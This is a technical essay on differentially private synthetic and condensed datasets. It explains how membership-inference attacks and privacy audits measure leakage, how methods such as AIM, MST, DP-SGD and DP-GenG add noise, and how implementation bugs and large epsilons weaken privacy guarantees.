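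Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate would reveal this leak, because the attacker can identify the exposed tenth without error, but it would not reveal a leak that affects only one person. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a "defence" that publishes only whether one named person was in the data. Across a dataset of 50,000 people, the true positive rate of any attack could exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass almost any test, and adding more people to the data would improve its score.

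Real models also expose people unevenly. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure each photograph's risk separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a membership attack identified about 4% of members overall, but it identified the most vulnerable photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs had wrong labels or were unusual, such as a boat on land.

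Aerni and colleagues used 500 mislabelled photographs as canaries, as Zhao and Zhang did, and trained only 64 models, because training 20,000 for each test is impractical. The attack did almost as well on these canaries as on the single most vulnerable photograph. Using the 500 most vulnerable real photographs would have given a true positive rate of only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few.

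They then tested five training methods that are meant to protect privacy but have no proof that they do. Data-free knowledge distillation, in which the final model sees only synthetic images, looked like one of the safest when they averaged over ordinary photographs. But the attack found 72.2% of the canaries, the second-worst result of the five.

A privacy test's average result is useful for estimating how many people a release would harm, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient with a rare disease is one of them.

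### Why a failed attack guarantees nothing

An attack gives only a lower bound on epsilon, and a better attack might raise it, so a low bound doesn't show that the real epsilon is small.

Dong and colleagues estimated an epsilon of 2.30 for their condensed data and compared it with generators that had a proven epsilon of 10. The lower figure doesn't show that the condensed data is more private, because 10 is an upper bound that holds against any attack, while 2.30 is at best a lower bound. The true epsilon could still be 10, or 1,000. Treating such an estimate as a measure of protection also makes data look more private when it is tested poorly, because a weaker attack produces a lower estimate.

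Carlini and colleagues point out that 2.30 was not a valid lower bound either, because Dong and colleagues ran the attack once and used the true and false positive rates at a single threshold, without allowing for chance. If an attack guesses at random, there is a one in eight chance that the three people it is most confident about are all members. A threshold that selects only those three then gives some true positives and no false ones, so the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is infinite, and so is the estimated epsilon.

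A confidence interval prevents this. The cautious attack described at the start identified 200 of 10,000 members and falsely accused 10 of 10,000 non-members, which gives an epsilon estimate of 3.0. With only ten false accusations, the true false accusation rate could easily be nearly twice as high. Allowing for chance in both rates, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that epsilon is at least 2.2.

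### Planting canaries at random

A sound test follows from these failures. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, recommend simulating an attack under conditions the tester controls:

1. The tester prepares a set of canary records.
2. A coin toss decides whether each canary goes into the real data.
3. The generator trains on the result and produces synthetic data.
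4. A simulated attacker, who sees the synthetic data and the full list of canaries, guesses which ones went in. The attacker may skip the uncertain ones.
5. The tester reports the share of correct guesses, with its margin of error, and converts it into a lower limit on epsilon.

The coin tosses ensure that the included canaries differ from the others only by chance. Without them, an attack can pick up differences unrelated to membership, as may have happened in the attack on condensed sets, where members and non-members probably came from different photograph collections.

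Audits of this kind used to need hundreds of training runs, because each run tested one record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that many independent coin tosses in a single run can do nearly the same job. If the generator is differentially private and delta is negligible, the chance of guessing any one toss correctly is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

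which is 73% for an epsilon of 1 and 88% for an epsilon of 2. Suppose the attacker makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. That is far too many for an epsilon of 1, and the 95% lower limit is about 1.6. If the attacker gets 50 right, the lower limit is zero, which would be the result for a perfectly private generator and also for an incompetent attacker.

An audit's lower bound on epsilon can be well below the true value, even with a strong attacker. Steinke and colleagues audited a model trained with DP-SGD and a proven epsilon of at most 4. Their attacker could see the model's weights at every step, but the audit showed only that epsilon was at least 1.8. Haney and colleagues add that some attacks that work over many runs cannot be detected in a single run.

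The leakage a test measures depends heavily on the choice of canaries. Records drawn at random from the data measure the average risk, and records from a minority group measure the risk to that group. Haney and colleagues found that attacks were much more successful on canaries designed for the generator under test. If a generator copies its list of possible values from the data, for example, a good canary has a value that no other record has, like the patient from Malta. Aerni and colleagues found the same with images. Mislabeled images were poor canaries for a method that learns mostly without labels, but when they used photographs from another collection as canaries, an attacker with access to the model found up to 65% of them.

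A privacy test must also use strong attacks. Haney and colleagues found that shadow modelling worked particularly well but that no single attack was best against every generator, so a tester should run several. Testers can also check that their attacks can detect a leak, as *CoRTeC* (2026) does by running the same attacks on 900 real training records presented as synthetic. If the attacks miss a leak that large, a low score on the actual release is not evidence that the release is private.

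A publisher that cannot add canaries can test with random records from the training data and a holdout set instead. This test is less sensitive to leakage because the tester cannot design the records. In this setting, most of Haney and colleagues' successful attacks exploited quirks of the particular generator. If the two groups were not split at random, the tester has to correct for the differences between them, as *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes.

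Haney and colleagues report a successful attack on every combination of dataset and generator they tried, although the generators very often passed open-source privacy tests run with default settings. They do not give the attacks' success rates, so it is unclear how serious these leaks were.

### What tests catch that proofs miss

Simple tests are still worth running because they can detect a generator that has copied its training data. Scassola and colleagues made deliberately leaky releases by mixing real training records with records from other people. The distance score rose with the share of training records and was about as high as any membership attack could achieve. A release that fails a distance test should not be published, except in small tables where matches are common anyway, but passing the test is not evidence that a release is safe.

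Attacks can also reveal that software does not provide the privacy guarantee proved for the method it implements. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) showed with 99.9999999% confidence that published code for a differentially private training method did not meet its stated guarantee.

A test can also show that a method protects people better than its proof guarantees. Aerni and colleagues ran DP-SGD with so little noise that its epsilon exceeded 100 million, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Yet their attacks found at least 5.5 times as many canaries with each of the other methods of similar accuracy than they did with DP-SGD, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

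## How differentially private synthetic and condensed datasets are built

Nearly all methods for making differentially private releases take measurements of the real data, such as counts, averages or gradients, add random noise to them, and build the release from the noisy measurements alone. Under the post-processing rule, the publisher can then correct impossible values, fit any model and draw any number of rows without weakening the privacy guarantee.

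Ordinary synthetic data can leak more when more rows are released. Annamalai and colleagues recovered more secrets from a million synthetic rows than from a hundred, because the sampling noise in each count averaged out. With a differentially private generator, an attacker who averages out the sampling noise can recover only the noisy measurements the generator was built from.

The rule covers only steps that do not use the real records. Choosing which columns to measure, finding the highest income and listing the diagnoses that occur all use them, so each needs its own noise unless the information comes from a public source.

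### How much noise a guarantee needs

The right amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the measurements. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide written mostly by Google researchers, give the usual rule for bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise:

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\times\Delta$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each measurement. The sensitivity, $\Delta$, is the farthest that adding or removing one record can move the whole list of measurements. The proof covers values of epsilon below 1. With epsilon close to 1 and delta equal to 0.00001, $\sigma$ is about 4.84 times $\Delta$.

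In the earlier example, a publisher released the averages of 10,000 yes/no attributes for 1,000 people, and an attack found 53% of the members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Someone who answered "yes" to everything would add 1 to each of the 10,000 totals. This moves the list of totals by $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, and the list of averages by $100/1{,}000=0.1$. Each average therefore needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.48, which makes it useless. Nearly all the true averages lie between 0.45 and 0.55, but about 30% of the noisy ones would fall below 0 or above 1.

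With 100,000 people, one person can move the averages by only 0.001, so the noise shrinks to about 0.005. A true average of 50% would typically come out between 49.5% and 50.5%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

The privacy limit is the same for both datasets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members, and the attack that used to find 53% would now find about 0.14%.

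A publisher with data on only 1,000 people can take fewer measurements instead. Ten averages have a sensitivity of about 0.003 and need noise of about 0.015, about the same as the chance variation in a sample of 1,000 people. Much of the research on private synthetic data is about how to allocate the privacy budget, the total epsilon and delta that the publisher allows, to the few measurements that matter most.

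### Choosing which tables to count

Marginals suit this approach because each person adds 1 to a single cell of a table, however many cells the table has. One table has a sensitivity of 1, and $k$ tables together have a sensitivity of $\sqrt{k}$. At an epsilon of 1, a single table needs noise of about 5 per cell. A dataset with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, and counting all of them would need noise of about 67 per cell. Counting 19 pairs would need about 21.

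MST, which won a 2018 competition held by the US standards agency NIST, links the columns in a tree, so 20 columns need only 19 pairs. According to Golob and colleagues, it scores each pair by how much one column reveals about the other, chooses the tree with the best total score and makes a noisy table of counts for each pair in that tree. The tables are inconsistent, so one may add up to 5,012 women and another to 4,987. A program called Private-PGM finds a single distribution over all the columns that fits the tables as closely as possible, and MST draws the artificial rows from it.

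A tree of pairs loses patterns that involve three columns at once. If a side effect appears only when someone takes two particular drugs together, the table pairing each drug with the side effect shows a weak link, but neither table shows that the combination causes it.

AIM, a later method, chooses its tables one at a time. The user first lists the tables that matter for the planned analysis, which may cover three or more columns. AIM then does the following:

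1. It counts each column separately, with noise, and fits a first model to the results.
2. It scores each table on the list by how badly the current model reproduces it, and picks one at random with the odds strongly in favour of high scores.
3. It counts that table with noise.
4. It refits the model to all the noisy tables so far.
5. If the model has barely improved, it allows more of the budget for the next round.
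6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, and then draws artificial rows from the model.

Step 2 uses some of the budget too, because it compares the model with the real data. The score in that step is

$$w\left(\sum_{\text{cells}}\big|\text{real count}-\text{model's count}\big|\;-\;0.8\,\sigma\,n\right),$$

where $w$ is the table's importance to the user, $n$ is its number of cells and $0.8\,\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in one cell. AIM counts a table only if doing so is likely to correct more error than the noise adds.

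Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, every table has an importance of 1, and the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 20, which gives an expected error of about 16 per cell. A table of smoking by lung disease has four cells, so its expected noise is 64. If the current model's counts for that table are off by 800 in total, its score is 800 − 64 = 736. A table of 200 diagnoses by 50 postcodes has 10,000 cells, so its expected noise is 160,000. With 10,000 patients, the model's counts can be off by at most 20,000, so the score is negative and AIM is very unlikely to choose this table. The synthetic data will then show differences in a diagnosis between postcodes only as far as the other tables imply them.

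### How well the tables work

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, compared eight private methods on five datasets. They trained classifiers on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. The table gives the F1 scores at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001. F1 measures how well a classifier performs, and a score of 1 means every answer is right.

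| Dataset | AIM | Diffusion model trained with DP-SGD | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US survey) | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Employment (US survey) | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Bank marketing | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Particle physics | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Loans | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

AIM was best or tied for best on all five, and PrivMRF, another marginal-based method, was close behind. Both were slow. Raising epsilon from 1 to 5 improved AIM's scores by at most 0.03, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from patterns its model leaves out rather than the noise.

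*Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that marginal-based methods consistently outperform private GANs on tabular data in recent benchmarks. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), about publishing behavioural health data, favours AIM over MST because a publisher can adapt AIM to the questions researchers want to ask.

These methods count categories, so they must first cut numerical columns into intervals, which can distort the data more than the noise does. In the Adult census data, capital gains run from 0 to 100,000, but 91% of people have none. With 100 equal intervals, everyone with no gains falls into the interval from 0 to 1,000, and converting that interval back to its midpoint gives them all a gain of 500. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend intervals that adapt to the data, but finding them uses some of the privacy budget.

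### Training a generator with noise

DP-SGD adds the noise during training. At each step, the software takes a random batch of $B$ records and computes each record's gradient $g_i$. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$, adds the gradients together with noise, and moves the weights in the opposite direction to the result:

$$\bar g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i} g_i\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

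No record can change the sum by more than $C$, so $C$ is the sensitivity. Each of the thousands of training steps adds to the privacy loss, and the software keeps a running total. Random batches reduce the privacy loss because a record that is not in a batch cannot affect that step.

The noise affects every weight, and a large network has millions of them. By comparison, 19 pairs of columns with ten values per column have only 1,900 cells. This helps explain why the diffusion model did poorly in the benchmark, even though it is among the best models for tables when there is no privacy requirement.

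A private GAN needs noise only when training the discriminator, the network that scores records as real or fake, because the generator, which produces the synthetic records, never sees the real data. The noise makes GAN training even less stable. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an evaluation in which private GANs failed to preserve even the statistics of single columns. For images, researchers got much better results by updating the discriminator many times, in some cases more than 50, between generator updates.

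PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) adds noise to models' votes instead of their gradients. The publisher splits the records into separate groups, trains an ordinary model on each group and releases only a noisy count of the votes. PATE-GAN uses this method for the judge. Suppose 100 models classify an artificial patient, and 90 label it fake. Each real person's record trained only one model, so it can change only one vote, and a little noise hides that change without changing the majority result. The drawback is that each model learns from little data. For example, a hospital with 10,000 patients and 100 models would have 100 patients for each model.

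Noisy training works better when the network has already learned most of what it needs from public data. The strongest private image generators are diffusion models trained on public photographs and then adapted to the private ones with DP-SGD. One version, DP-LDM, updates only about 10% of the weights during adaptation, which saves computation and improves the results. For text, Ponomareva and colleagues say that adapting a pretrained language model with DP-SGD gives the best quality if the publisher has enough records and computing power. High-resolution images are still difficult, according to *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark of private image generators.

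Language models can use the meaning of a table's column names, for example to generate few teenagers with doctorates. But when researchers fine-tune a model on a private table in the ordinary way, the noise added for privacy stops it from learning even the format of a row. Two teams solved this by training the model first on made-up or public rows, without noise, and then on the private ones. In one team's comparison, AIM still did significantly better than the language model.

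### Asking a model for candidates and counting votes

Private Evolution generates synthetic images with a pretrained model, without training anything on the private data. The model first generates a pool of random images. For each private image, the software gives one vote to the closest image in the pool. It then adds noise to the vote totals and keeps the images with high noisy totals. The model makes variations of these, and the process repeats. Each private image adds one vote per round, so the sensitivity of the vote totals in each round is 1. The company that runs the model never receives a private image.

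Private Evolution works better when the private data resemble the model's training data. On CIFAR-10, it used a model trained on ImageNet, which has many photographs of the same kinds of object. At an epsilon of 0.67, it matched the image quality that earlier methods reached at about 32. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, classifiers trained on its output had 79.6% accuracy at an epsilon of about 7.6, while adapting a model with DP-SGD gave 91.1% at an epsilon of 10. Private Evolution also worked with a private set of only 100 cat photographs, too few for most training methods.

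Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, adapted the idea to tables. An earlier attempt that used a language model to generate rows had worked poorly. Their method, Tab-PE, uses no pretrained model and makes variations by changing values at random. Because the votes are based on comparing whole rows, the method can pick up patterns across many columns without making a separate table of counts for each pattern.

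To test this, the researchers made data in which the label depends on whether an even or odd number of columns have positive values. A table that leaves out any of those columns shows no pattern. With five columns and an epsilon of 1, Tab-PE had an AUC of 80%. Every other method tested, including AIM, did no better than guessing, although they allowed tables large enough to contain the whole pattern.

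On real data with complex patterns, Tab-PE beat its rivals but still lost a lot of accuracy. On a dataset of artificial characters, classifiers trained on its synthetic rows were 49% accurate, compared with 40% for the best marginal-based method, 23% for AIM and 81% for real data. Simple patterns dominate the datasets that most benchmarks use, and there Tab-PE was about 1 percentage point less accurate than AIM. However, it ran up to 28 times faster. AIM is therefore the natural choice for an ordinary table with a known list of questions, and Tab-PE is worth trying if combinations of many columns matter or AIM takes too long.

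### Condensing with noisy gradients and features

Private condensation applies the same pattern to the matching methods. Private Set Generation (PSG) is a form of gradient matching. As Chen and Selvan describe it, PSG computes the gradient for each real image, shrinks the long ones, averages all the gradients and adds noise to the average. It then adjusts the condensed images until their gradients match the noisy average.

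*Differentially Private Dataset Condensation*, by Zheng and Li, introduces NDPDC, a private form of distribution matching designed partly in response to the faulty claim of "privacy for free". The condensed images start as random noise because starting from private images would leak information about them. In each step, the software passes a random sample of real images from one class through a network with random weights. It shrinks each image's features to a length of at most 1, adds them up and adds noise to the sum. It then changes the condensed images so that their features come closer to the noisy sum. Each real image belongs to only one class, so condensing ten classes causes no more privacy loss than condensing one.

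Zheng and Li acknowledge that a model trained directly on the real images with DP-SGD may be more accurate. Condensed images also let someone train one model on data from several owners. Each owner can send a private condensed set, and the recipient can train on all of them as often as needed.

PSG and NDPDC both use the real data each time they adjust the synthetic images. If the images need 200,000 adjustments, the privacy budget must be split across 200,000 measurements, so each one needs more noise.

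Dosser, by Zheng and colleagues, separates measuring the real data from adjusting the synthetic images. It takes 10,000 noisy measurements, stores them with the random networks that produced them, and then adjusts the images 200,000 times using stored measurements picked at random. By the post-processing rule, reusing a measurement adds no privacy loss. Some private generators already measured the real data only once. For example, *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) describes methods for tables that extract statistical features from the real data, add noise, and train a generator on the noisy features alone.

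Dosser also adds noise to fewer values. The random networks produce 2,048 feature values per image, many of which carry little information about what the image shows, so Dosser keeps only the 500 directions along which the features vary most. Finding these directions from the private images would use up some of the privacy budget, so for CIFAR-10 Dosser finds them from 1,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion, a public pretrained model.

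The table compares the accuracy of models trained on condensed CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1.

| Method | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| PSG | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| NDPDC | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Dosser | 50.6% | 52.3% |
| DP-GenG | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Distribution matching without privacy | 52.1% | 60.6% |

The DP-GenG results and PSG's 35.9% come from a later study, and the other results come from Zheng and colleagues. The two studies' scores for NDPDC differ by less than half a point, so comparing results across them is reasonable.

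Dosser's loss of only 1.5 points at 10 images per class understates the effect of privacy, because its scores include an extra technique that splits each condensed image into several smaller ones and enlarges them. The non-private figures appear to come from standard distribution matching, which doesn't use this technique. Without it, Dosser reached 44.2% at 10 images per class and 49.1% at 50, so privacy probably lowered accuracy by about 8 points at 10 images per class and 11 or 12 points at 50.

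Most of Dosser's gain comes from reusing measurements. With the splitting technique alone, the method reached 41.7% at 10 images per class. Reusing the measurements raised this to 47.7%, and the Stable Diffusion images added another 2.9 points. Those images help because Stable Diffusion can easily generate cats and trucks. A hospital with unusual scans would have to train a private generator instead, which uses up privacy budget and may not work well with little data. Zheng and colleagues did this for two simpler datasets, using 20% of the budget.

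### Starting from a private generator

*DP-GENG* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on a generator. It first uses a private method, such as Private Evolution, to make a large set of artificial images. Condensation starts from a representative selection of these images instead of random noise. The whole set is used to train the networks that extract features, instead of leaving their weights random. It is also used to pretrain a classifier, which DP-SGD then adapts to the real images. The classifier stops the privacy noise from pushing a condensed image towards the features of the wrong class, for example from cat to dog.

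The real images enter the process three times: for the generator, for the noisy feature matching and for the classifier. Shi and colleagues divide the budget between them. They give each part a privacy parameter $\mu$, which is larger when there is less noise, and the total is the square root of the sum of the squares. At an epsilon of 10, the total is 2.0, and the best split they tested was

$$\sqrt{0.27^2+1.48^2+1.30^2}\approx 2.0.$$

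The generator used less than 2% of this sum of squares, because it had already learned most of what it needed from public images. With this split, models trained on 50 condensed images per class were 65.5% accurate, compared with 57.2% for a nearly equal split.

At 10 images per class and an epsilon of 1, DP-GenG did better than distribution matching without privacy. But DP-GenG also used a generator trained on public images and packed several pictures into each condensed one, so the comparison doesn't show that privacy didn't reduce accuracy. Condensation itself improved accuracy a lot. Ten images per class taken directly from Private Evolution gave only 25.0% accuracy, against 53.5% for DP-GenG.

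Shi and colleagues also ran the membership attack LiRA, which found 0.10% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as guessing, compared with 0.82% for distribution matching without privacy. This average would be weak evidence on its own, but the proof also limits the risk for the most exposed photograph. At an epsilon of 10, the attack found 0.14% of the members, while the proof's total $\mu$ of 2.0 allows up to about 14%.

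DP-SGD is still more efficient for a publisher who wants only one model. The earlier DP-SGD models that Carlini and colleagues cited reached 64% and 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 2. DP-GenG needed an epsilon of 10 and 50 images per class to match them.

### What the noise costs small groups

The privacy guarantee does not ensure accuracy. *Private Evolution Converges* (2025) notes that most of the methods that work well in practice have no proven accuracy. Average scores also hide larger relative errors for small groups, because the noise in a count is the same size for a group of 10 people as for a group of 10,000. The table shows the typical error at an epsilon of 1, as a share of the true count.

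| People in the group | One table counted | 100 tables counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 48% | 484% |

Some software deliberately removes small groups by merging all categories whose noisy counts fall below three standard deviations of the noise. This preparation step is common, and the benchmark of eight methods also used it. If the standard deviation is 20, nearly every diagnosis with well under 60 patients becomes "other". This prevents the noise from adding false patients with rare diseases, but researchers can no longer use the data to study those diseases.

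Condensed images show the same effect. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so each photograph makes up a larger share of its class and hiding it takes more noise. At an epsilon of 1 and 50 condensed images per class, DP-GenG's accuracy was 55.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.0% for distribution matching without privacy. On CIFAR-100 it was 25.9%, compared with 43.6%. DP-GenG's accuracy was therefore about a tenth lower on CIFAR-10 and two fifths lower on CIFAR-100. A hospital with 50 patients in a class would need even more noise.

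Records that the network predicts badly tend to have large gradients, and DP-SGD clips large gradients the most. The network therefore learns less from people whose records differ from the rest.

A higher epsilon reduces the noise but weakens the limit on attacks. Pooling records is better where possible. If ten hospitals with similar patients combine their data, a group of 100 becomes a group of 1,000 and the noise stays the same.

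Differential privacy protects the very smallest groups by making their counts inaccurate. Noise of about 5 in a count hides the only widowed fisherman in a dataset, and it would also hide three patients who had the same rare reaction to a drug.

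## Where differentially private releases fall short

Noise hides small groups in the data, and the privacy guarantee can still be weak. Its strength depends on the epsilon the publisher chose, whether the software adds the noise that the proof assumes, and whether the guarantee covers a whole person or only one row about them.

### What an epsilon allows an attacker to believe

Differential privacy limits how far a release can change an attacker's belief that someone's record was in the data. Let $p$ be the probability the attacker assigned to this beforehand and $p'$ the probability afterwards. With delta set aside,

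$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At an epsilon of 1, a release can raise an attacker's odds from even to at most 2.7 to 1, which is 73% certainty.

| Epsilon | Odds multiply by at most | Attacker starts at 50% | Attacker starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Differential privacy limits how much a release can reveal about any one record, even to an attacker who knows all the others. At an epsilon of 8, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

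A differentially private release can also expose people if its delta is too large. A procedure that published each person's full record with a probability of 1%, and otherwise published nothing about them, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 0.01, but in a dataset of 10,000 people it would expose about 100. A publisher therefore needs a delta far below one divided by the number of people.

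### Why publishers choose large values

Publishers choose large values of epsilon because small ones can make the data too inaccurate to be useful. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe a release they designed with Israel's Ministry of Health. In trials on public American birth records, an epsilon of 1 or less did not produce data of adequate quality. They settled on 9.98, partly because a total below 10 was in the middle of the range used in earlier releases.

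That precedent shows what is customary but provides little evidence about the risk. Hod and Canetti concede that an epsilon near 10 gives only a very weak guarantee against the strongest attacker. They rely on evidence that realistic attackers, who see only the published rows, do much worse than the theoretical upper bound allows.

### An attack that knows what the generator counted

MAMA-MIA is a membership attack that tests this argument. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* for generators that build synthetic data from noisy tables of counts. Like DOMIAS, it compares the synthetic data with auxiliary data, but it looks only at the tables the generator probably used, since any trace of the person must have come through them.

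The attacker knows the algorithm and its settings, and has auxiliary data. The attacker runs the algorithm 50 times on random samples of the auxiliary data, stopping each run once it has chosen its tables, and notes how often it chose each one. The score for a person $t$ is then

$$\zeta(t)=\sum_{F} w_F\,\frac{\hat P_{\text{synthetic}}(F(t))}{\hat P_{\text{auxiliary}}(F(t))},$$

where $F$ is a table, $w_F$ is how often the algorithm chose it, and $\hat P(F(t))$ is the share of records with the same values as $t$ in that table's columns. If the algorithm usually counts occupation by marital status, and widowed fishermen make up 0.3% of the synthetic data but 0.1% of the auxiliary data, that table adds a ratio of 3 to a widowed fisherman's score.

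Golob and colleagues attacked MST, PrivBayes (a private Bayesian network) and Private-GSD, which evolves a synthetic dataset until it matches the noisy counts. They fitted each generator to 1,000 records of demographic data. The table gives the average AUC over 30 trials, where random guessing scores 50%.

| Epsilon | MST | PrivBayes | Private-GSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| 3.2 | 54% | 54% | 55% |
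| 10 | 61% | 58% | 60% |
| 100 | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 90% | 66% |

At an epsilon of 1, the attack had little or no success. At 10, it clearly beat guessing but fell far short of the near certainty that the guarantee permits. These results support Hod and Canetti's argument as it applies to typical people. But Golob and colleagues picked their targets at random, so the averages are weak evidence about people whose records are most isolated.

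The attack worked better when it was built for the algorithm that generated the data. On MST's output at an epsilon of 10, the version built for MST scored 61% and the version built for PrivBayes scored only 54%. Against MST at that epsilon, the attack took 14 minutes to score all the targets, while a shadow-modelling attack with 500 shadow datasets took about four and a half hours and scored 57%. Golob and colleagues suggest that a publisher could weaken the attack by choosing some of MST's tables by hand, because an attacker cannot learn those by running the default software. This defence relies on keeping the choices secret, whereas the differential privacy guarantee holds without secrecy.

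### How close an attack can get to the ceiling

Low scores can also come from weak attacks, so Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro gave attackers increasing amounts of help in *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024). They audited six implementations of three private generators. For each experiment, they trained 10,000 models, some with a target record and some without it, and used the attacker's success to calculate a lower bound on epsilon.

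When MST was run with an epsilon of 4, an attacker who saw only the synthetic rows could not establish any leakage, even on tiny datasets built to make the target stand out. An attacker who also saw the fitted model established a lower bound on epsilon of about 3.1, so the proven limit of 4 is close to the model's worst-case leakage. Publishing only the rows hid most of this leakage from known attacks on MST, but the rows from one version of PrivBayes were enough to establish a lower bound of 2.6.

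Part of the gap also comes from how publishers state the guarantee. MST and AIM add Gaussian noise, and *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) measured the leak with $\mu$, a parameter that describes this noise directly. For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.01, the software's own accounting gave a $\mu$ of 0.45. At that $\mu$, the best possible attacker who starts at even odds is right about 59% of the time, compared with the 73% that epsilon alone would suggest. The audit reached a $\mu$ of 0.43, very close to the true limit of 0.45.

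Ganev and colleagues got this result in artificial conditions. The data were ten identical records, with or without an eleventh that differed from them in every column, and the attacker saw the noisy counts. Earlier audits at an epsilon of 1 had found no leakage. Ganev and colleagues attribute this to how those audits chose the threshold for deciding that someone's record was in the data, which could produce so many false positives that the leakage estimate fell to zero.

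### Ranges and categories read from the real data

The proof covers only the software's differentially private steps, and many programs read each column's range and list of categories from the real data before those steps begin. A value that only one person has, such as the Maltese birthplace in the earlier example, can then appear in the synthetic data and identify that person, however much noise the program adds to the counts.

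Stadler and colleagues found this flaw in code for PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, and Annamalai and colleagues later found it in four of their six implementations. In nine of the experiments, a shadow-modelling attack detected the violation with an AUC of at least 95%, while the distance to the closest record gave results close to guessing.

In *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether a record was in the sensitive dataset when the software read column ranges directly from the data, whichever generator the researchers used. Using part of the privacy budget to estimate the ranges privately made the same attack no better than guessing, even for the most exposed targets, but it also made the synthetic data 2.5% to 8% less useful on average. *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) reports the same leak with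 four methods of dividing columns into intervals. Taking the ranges from a trusted outside source, such as a census codebook, uses none of the privacy budget, and both papers recommend it where such a source exists.

### Bugs in the noise itself

Annamalai and colleagues also found errors that affected the noise. One library reused the same random seed, so its noise was the same every time. An old version of a PrivBayes program added too little noise, and the audit found epsilons of at least 2.03 and 3.92 where the stated values were 1 and 2. Another program, which had passed expert review in the 2018 NIST competition, used the exact size of the dataset to decide when to stop training. With one unusual setting, the audit found an epsilon of at least 35.8 where the stated value was 0.1.

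PATE-GAN has fared worse. Its privacy guarantee depends on each voting model seeing a separate share of the records. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public implementations, three of them from members of the team that invented the method. All six leaked more information than their stated privacy guarantees allowed, with 19 privacy violations in total. Two used a single network that saw every record instead of separate voting models. In another, an indexing error gave every voting model the same share of the data. One miscalculated delta because its code used a bitwise operator instead of Python's exponentiation operator.

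Most audits that approach the theoretical limit need artificial data and access to the model. These leaks were large enough to detect in a real medical dataset, even though the attacker saw only the synthetic records.

One of the violations may explain PATE-GAN's strong published results. The original program copied the exact number of records with each label from the real data. On a credit dataset in which 0.17% of the records were positive, classifiers trained on its output at an epsilon of 1 had an AUC of 87.6% when the program used these counts, close to the 87.4% in the original paper. Without the counts, the AUC was 50%, the same as guessing. Ganev and colleagues reported the bugs in June 2024, and the developers had fixed none of them by February 2025.

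### One row, one person, many releases

Even when implemented correctly, differential privacy protects only what the publisher defined as a record. If the guarantee covers one row and a person has $k$ rows, the guarantee for that person weakens to $k$ times epsilon. Clients of the Czech bank in the MIDST competition typically had nearly 200 transactions each, so an epsilon of 1 per transaction would be an epsilon of nearly 200 per client, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. The publisher can protect whole clients instead by limiting how many rows each one contributes, but that requires adding more noise or discarding data.

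The same arithmetic applies to families. If each person has an epsilon of 1, a household of five has an epsilon of 5, which allows an attacker who starts at even odds to be right up to 99.3% of the time. The MAMA-MIA attack won a 2023 contest to determine whether a household of at least five people was in the data. At an epsilon of 1, it scored 61% against MST and 65% against PrivBayes, where guessing scores 50%. Against single people, it had scored 55% and 49%, although those datasets had 1,000 records rather than 10,000.

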